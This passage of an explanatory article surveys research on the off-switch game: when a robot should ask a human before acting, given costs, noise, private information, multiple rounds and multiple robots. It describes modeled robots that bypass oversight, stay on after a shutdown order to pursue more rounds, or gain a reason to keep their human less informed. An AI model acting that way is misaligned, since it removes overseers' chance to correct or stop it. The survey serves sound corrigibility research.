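| 0 | 0.5 |
| 0.026 | 0.4 |
| 0.059 | 0.25 |
| 0.083 | 0 |

A cost of 0.026 is less than 3% of what the robot expects the plan to be worth, but it lowers the threshold by a fifth.

A cost of asking, c, also creates a noise threshold where there was none. If μ = 0 and asking is free, the robot defers at every finite noise level, but its gain shrinks to about σ²/(4β) when β is large. With a cost, it should therefore stop asking at a β of roughly σ²/(4c), which is 10 for σ = 1 and c = 0.025. A confident robot may have no reason to ask even a perfect human. With σ = 1 and c = 0.01, this happens once |μ| is above about 1.94.

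The veto test also becomes stricter. Asking has a cost even when the human says yes, so the harm her vetoes prevent must at least equal the total cost of all the questions.

When asking has a cost, questions about small decisions are the first to stop being worthwhile. If μ, σ and β all shrink by a factor of ten, so does Δ, but the human may need just as long to answer. In the second hotel story, Rob gains only 0.5 by asking a rational Alice, and the harm of interrupting her dinner with a message could easily exceed that.

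In *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game*, Benavoli and colleagues charge for messages in proportion to their length. The robot has already received the human's stated preferences, so only the cost of the extra messages needed for deferring affects its choice. They prove that a robot with no uncertainty should then never defer, even to a rational human. Without the charge, such a robot gets the same payoff from deferring as from its best alternative, so any cost makes deferring worse. An uncertain robot defers if its expected gain from deferring is at least the cost of those extra messages.

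Benavoli and colleagues conclude that someone who values the off switch should not penalize messages to the robot. That is sensible if the penalty is a design choice. If it represents the human's time, omitting it makes the robot ask more often than is good for her, although a designer might accept that loss in return for more oversight.

They also describe the robot that doesn't defer as disabling its off switch, which is too strong here. In the basic game, "acting" covers both going ahead without asking and blocking the switch. A cost of asking gives the robot a reason to go ahead without asking, but no reason to block the switch. If the human can reach the switch without being asked, the robot loses nothing by leaving it alone.

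### Many rounds and long plans

*CIRL Corrigibility is Fragile* (Freedman and Gleave, 2022) examines what happens to deference when questions have a cost, the human makes mistakes, or the game lasts more than one round. A "corrigible" robot here is one that gives people the chance to shut it down. The paper's argument about cost is informal, but it shows how the three changes interact.

Freedman and Gleave first consider how the number of rounds affects obedience. Suppose a robot has 100 rounds and two possible actions, worth −1 and 1 each time. In the first round it proposes the bad action, and the human orders it to shut down. If this were the only round, the robot would obey, because shutting down is worth 0. With 99 rounds left, it does better to stay on and propose the other action. Freedman and Gleave restore obedience by giving the human a third answer, "wait", which rejects the proposal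 but leaves the robot on. If she orders a shutdown anyway, the robot can infer that it has no better action to propose.

In a game with many rounds, the robot may also propose whole plans, with branches for different circumstances. People find long plans harder to judge than single actions, so Freedman and Gleave expect the human's mistakes to increase with the length of the plan. The robot could instead ask about one small step at a time, but then the number of questions grows with the number of steps.

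Suppose a plan has ten steps whose values are independent, each with μ = σ = 1. The whole plan has a mean of 10 and a variance of 10, so its threshold is 10/(2 × 10) = 0.5, the same as for a single step. Asking a rational human about the whole plan gains only 0.0007, because the ten steps together are almost certain to do more good than harm, but asking about each step gains 0.83 in total, because she can remove the bad ones. Separate questions are therefore better if each costs less than 0.083. If each costs more, the robot should carry out all ten steps without asking.

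Freedman and Gleave describe a household robot that asks whether it should shut down whenever it is about to pick up a mug, rinse a plate or touch a cushion. This robot would be safe but almost useless. The best robot would skip some of these questions but still value the human's feedback and shut down if told to. Freedman and Gleave are unsure whether to call this robot corrigible, and suggest treating corrigibility as a matter of degree. In their examples, robots that fall short of the strict definition usually pause or do something cautious, and are unlikely to carry out a plan that the human has just rejected.

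One commenter on their post doubts that small steps are always safe to approve, because a person checking the individual bits that an AI system sends over the internet would have little idea what those bits would do. In the off-switch game, breaking up a plan can leave the human unable to tell what U is, and the threshold formula does not cover that problem.

### When the robot knows something the human doesn't

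The basic game assumes that the human knows U. In *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, Garber and colleagues let both players have private information, while keeping the human perfectly rational and attaching no penalty to asking. They show that the robot may still do better by not deferring.

In their File Deletion Game, a human wants an assistant to delete some files. Her computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system, with equal probability, and only she knows which. The assistant has some code for the job, which is equally likely to be legacy code, written for version 1.0, or modern code, written for version 2.0. Only the assistant knows which kind it is. Running the code has these payoffs, and not running it is worth 0:

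| | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

Suppose the assistant always asks. On version 1.0, the human faces an even chance of gaining 3 or losing 5, so she refuses. On version 2.0, she faces an even chance of losing 1 or gaining 5, so she agrees. The code runs only on version 2.0, and the average payoff over the four cases is (−1 + 5)/4 = 1.

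The assistant does better to run legacy code without asking and to ask only about modern code. Legacy code then earns +3 on version 1.0 and −1 on version 2.0, while modern code runs only on version 2.0, for +5. The average is 7/4, which Garber and colleagues show is the best the pair can do. An assistant that never asked would average only 1/2, so the human's knowledge is still valuable. It doesn't help with legacy code because she refuses it on version 1.0, where it works, and agrees to it on version 2.0, where it fails.

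These mistakes come from ignorance and are unlike choice noise. Suppose an assistant with legacy code believes that U is either 3 or −1, with μ = 1 and σ = 2. If the human knew U and had β = 0, deferring would be worth 1.5 and Δ would be +0.5. The human in this example is just as rational, but she allows the plan when it is worth −1 and blocks it when it is worth 3. Deferring to her is therefore worth −0.5, and Δ is −1.5.

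No value of β describes such a person, because a Boltzmann human is always more likely to allow a better plan than a worse one. More time to think, or a second question, can reduce noise, but a rational person who lacks a fact will give the same wrong answer however often the robot asks. She will correct it as soon as someone tells her the fact. If the assistant could tell her which kind of code it had, it could always defer, and the average payoff would rise to 2.

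Garber and colleagues prove a general version of this. If the robot has no useful information that the human lacks, always deferring is optimal, even if she doesn't know everything. If the human has no useful information that the robot lacks, never deferring is optimal.

### Why a better-informed human may get fewer questions

Between those two extremes, giving the human more information can make the robot defer less. Garber and colleagues prove it with a variant of the same game. There are now three equally likely versions of the operating system and two equally likely kinds of code:

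| | Code A | Code B |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +1 | −5 |
| Version 1.1 | −2 | +3 |
| Version 2.0 | +3 | +3 |

At first, the human can see only the first digit of the version number. She refuses if it is 1, because the four possible payoffs then average −0.75, and agrees if it is 2. Later, she can see the whole number. She still refuses on version 1.0, but she now agrees on version 1.1, where the two kinds of code average +0.5. The average payoffs for each kind of code are:

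| What the human sees | Ask about A | Run A without asking | Ask about B | Run B without asking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First digit only | 1 | 0.67 | 1 | 0.33 |
| Whole number | 0.33 | 0.67 | 2 | 0.33 |

When she sees only the first digit of the version number, it is worth asking her about both kinds of code. When she sees the whole number, her answers become much better for code B but worse for code A, because she agrees to run A on version 1.1, where it does harm. The assistant should therefore stop asking about A. It then asks only half as often, but the best average payoff rises from 1 to 4/3.

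This can happen even if the human infers nothing from being asked. She might work out that a question must be about code B, but she would give the same answers if she didn't. Garber and colleagues show that if she ignores what the robot's question reveals, giving her more information can lower the payoff in some games. The robot could then have a reason to keep her less informed.

Other obvious remedies, such as giving the robot less information or more ways to communicate, can also make it defer less. The full version of the paper gives examples of games in which adding one possible message turns a robot that always defers into one that almost never does. If the robot can communicate everything it knows, however, always deferring is optimal again.

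In most of these examples the human ends up better off even though the robot defers less. But Garber and colleagues argue that the model's payoff may leave out some of what she cares about, in which case she has lost a chance to object. They leave open how often such cases arise outside constructed examples.

### Asking as a warning

*A Contextual-Bandit Oversight Game with Two-Sided Informational Asymmetry* (Tong, 2026) combines private information with a cost of asking. A warehouse robot plans a fast grab from a high shelf. Its sensors show that a bracket is about to give way, which the floor operator can't see. The grab is worth 430 to her if the bracket is sound and −840 if it is faulty, and she thinks there is a 30% chance that it is faulty. She therefore expects the grab to be worth 0.7 × 430 − 0.3 × 840 = 49, and would approve it if the robot asked. Asking would cost 100 and change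 nothing, so the robot makes the grab without asking, and the load probably falls.

The outcome is different if both sides understand that the robot asks only when it has found a fault. The question is then a warning, and the operator stops the grab. The robot still has to decide whether the warning is worth its cost, because it doesn't know her preferences and she might be someone who would want the grab to go ahead anyway. In Tong's model, it should ask if the probability that she would want to stop exceeds

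cost of asking/(harm avoided − cost of oversight).

Oversight is free in this example, so the threshold is 100/840, or about 12%. The robot puts the probability at 50%, so it should ask. The operator's own estimate of the risk doesn't enter the formula, because she learns about the fault from the question. An operator who ignored what the question implied would step in only if she already thought a fault was more than about 34% likely.

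A robot that asked about every shelf would lose this benefit, because the operator would learn nothing from its questions. Tong suggests that designers make questions credible, or rare enough to be informative. The example assumes that the robot can only act or ask. In the off-switch game it could also shut itself down, which would protect the shelf without having to convince the operator, but would lose the benefit of acting if she was willing to take the risk.

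### Two robots with one manager

In the advertising example from Agrawal and colleagues, a robot with μ = 0.48 and σ = 1 asks a marketing manager with β = 1 before it launches a campaign. Its μ is just below the limit of 0.5. Suppose there are two such robots, each in charge of one campaign. Each expects its own campaign to be worth 0.48 and the other's −0.48, with a standard deviation of 1 for both. If both campaigns run, the firm splits its budget, and the result is worth 0.4U₁ + 0.6U₂, where U₁ and U₂ are what the campaigns would be worth alone.

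In the table, the first number in each cell is the payoff that robot 1 expects, and the second is the payoff that robot 2 expects:

| | Robot 2 launches | Robot 2 asks | Robot 2 drops its campaign |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robot 1 launches | −0.10, 0.10 | 0.41, 0.03 | 0.48, −0.48 |
| Robot 1 asks | −0.18, 0.39 | 0.39, 0.40 | 0.49, 0.01 |
| Robot 1 drops its campaign | −0.48, 0.48 | 0.01, 0.49 | 0, 0 |

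If either robot drops its campaign, the other's best choice is to ask, with an expected payoff of 0.49. But if both robots plan to ask, robot 1 can raise its expected payoff from 0.39 to 0.41 by launching instead. Robot 2 then expects 0.03 from asking and 0.10 from launching, so it launches too. Robot 1 has no reason to switch back, since asking would now give it an expected −0.18. Both robots launching is the only pure Nash equilibrium, meaning the only combination of definite choices in which neither robot would gain by switching alone.

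Both robots expect a lower payoff from this outcome than if both had asked. Each launches because the manager might approve only the other campaign, which the robot estimates to be harmful. Agrawal and colleagues assume that the robots choose simultaneously and can't communicate. A binding agreement to ask would leave each robot better off by its own estimate.

The single-robot threshold explains the change. When robot 2 launches, robot 1 is no longer choosing between its own campaign and nothing. It is choosing between both campaigns and campaign 2 alone, so what matters is the difference that its own launch makes:

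(0.4U₁ + 0.6U₂) − U₂ = 0.4U₁ − 0.4U₂.

Robot 1 expects this difference to be 0.384. If its errors about the two campaigns are independent, the variance is 0.32 and the noise threshold is 0.32/(2 × 0.384), or about 0.42, compared with 1.04 when robot 1 is alone. The same calculation for robot 2 gives about 0.63. The manager's β of 1 is above both thresholds. Agrawal and colleagues call the rule behind this calculation the marginal contribution principle. If the other robot acts, a robot defers exactly when it would defer in a single-robot game where U is the difference its own action makes.

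This example depends on the robots disagreeing and on the manager being noisy. If both robots expected 0.48 from each campaign, the difference would average 0, and neither would launch just because the other had. With a perfectly rational manager, asking would give each robot at least as much as its other options, whatever the other robot did.

### Why additive payoffs preserve deference

If the two campaigns don't affect each other, running both is worth U₁ + U₂. Robot 1's campaign then adds (U₁ + U₂) − U₂ = U₁, the same as if robot 2 didn't exist, so robot 1's threshold doesn't change.

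The same is true if both robots ask. The manager then chooses both campaigns, either one alone, or neither. Under the softmax rule, she chooses both with probability proportional to exp((U₁ + U₂)/β), which equals exp(U₁/β) times exp(U₂/β), so her choice among the four options is equivalent to two separate choices, one for each campaign. Agrawal and colleagues prove that if each robot would defer alone, each will defer whatever the other does. The result holds for any number of robots and any beliefs with finite means.

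A small interaction between two robots' actions can change whether a robot asks. Suppose running both campaigns adds a fixed bonus of 0.15, perhaps because each advertisement makes people notice the other. When robot 2 launches, robot 1's contribution is then U₁ + 0.15. If robot 1 has μ = 0.4 and σ = 1, and its manager has β = 1, it asks without the bonus because its mean is within the limit of 0.5. With the bonus, its contribution has a mean of 0.55, so it launches without asking. If μ were 0.48, any bonus above 0.02 would make it launch.

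Interactions can also increase deference. If running both campaigns loses 0.15 instead, the robot with μ = 0.48 has an expected contribution of 0.33 and is further inside the limit. Agrawal and colleagues call the additive case "knife-edge". The term is accurate for the guarantee that every robot that defers alone will keep deferring, but some robots are well inside the limit. One with μ = 0.2 would still defer with a bonus of up to 0.3.

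Dable-Heath and colleagues had already studied off-switch games with several agents. They found special cases in which a designer could get the agents to defer by giving them suitable beliefs about the game and the human's rationality. The advertising example shows why each robot's beliefs have to cover the other robots' actions as well as its own plan.

### Neth's two reasons not to defer

Neth questions the assumptions about the robot. It might not defer, either because it does not value learning what the human wants or because it doubts that her answer will reveal this.

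The first reason is that the robot may not maximize expected utility. The threshold proof assumes that it does when comparing the average value of deferring with μ and 0. One alternative Neth discusses is risk-weighted expected utility, which the philosopher Lara Buchak developed for agents that pay special attention to bad outcomes. Such an agent starts from the worst possible payoff and adds each improvement on it, weighted by less than its probability, for example by the square of the probability.

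Applying this version of the rule to a plan worth either +v or −v shows how the threshold moves:

| Probability that the plan is good | Human accuracy required by an ordinary robot | Human accuracy required by a risk-weighted robot |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 90% | 89% |
| 60% | 60% | 74% |

At 90%, both robots would act if they didn't ask. Acting is risky, so the cautious robot is slightly more willing to ask. At 60%, the ordinary robot would still act, but the cautious one would switch itself off, which carries no risk. Asking adds the risk that the human approves a bad plan, so the cautious robot requires a more reliable human before it will ask. Caution can therefore make a robot defer less, but in this example the robot that stops deferring switches itself off instead of acting.

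Neth also considers robots with imprecise probabilities, which have a range of beliefs instead of a single one. If such a robot has σ = 1 and a μ somewhere between 0.3 and 1, its threshold could be anywhere from 0.5 to 1.67. If the human's noise is within that range, the formula doesn't determine whether the robot should defer.

A third possibility is that the robot maximizes expected utility but isn't certain that it will update its beliefs correctly. Neth thinks this is likely, because exact updating is computationally intractable in general and any physical system can malfunction. This doubt has no effect in the basic game, since a robot that has deferred doesn't act on what it learns. It matters if the robot hears the human's answer and then makes the decision itself.

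Neth's second reason is that the human's answer may not reliably reflect her preferences. Rob might mishear Alice, or she might lie, deceive herself or answer strategically. The threshold proof already allows for wrong answers, so this reason conflicts only with the proof's assumption that they become rare as the stakes rise. For example, a speech recognizer that confuses "yes" with "no" could produce errors at a constant rate, like those behind the 1.2% limit in the second hotel story.

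The two reasons not to ask apply most directly to different versions of the game. Misleading answers are a reason not to ask if the human's answer takes effect automatically. If the robot keeps the final decision, only a robot that doesn't value learning would prefer not to hear the answer.

Designers might try to restore deference by building a robot that assumes people never send misleading signals. Neth doubts this would work, because many real tasks require an accurate model of human psychology. A robot that believed nobody misled anyone would do badly at Diplomacy, a board game of negotiation and betrayal, and developers would be unlikely to put it in charge of anything important.
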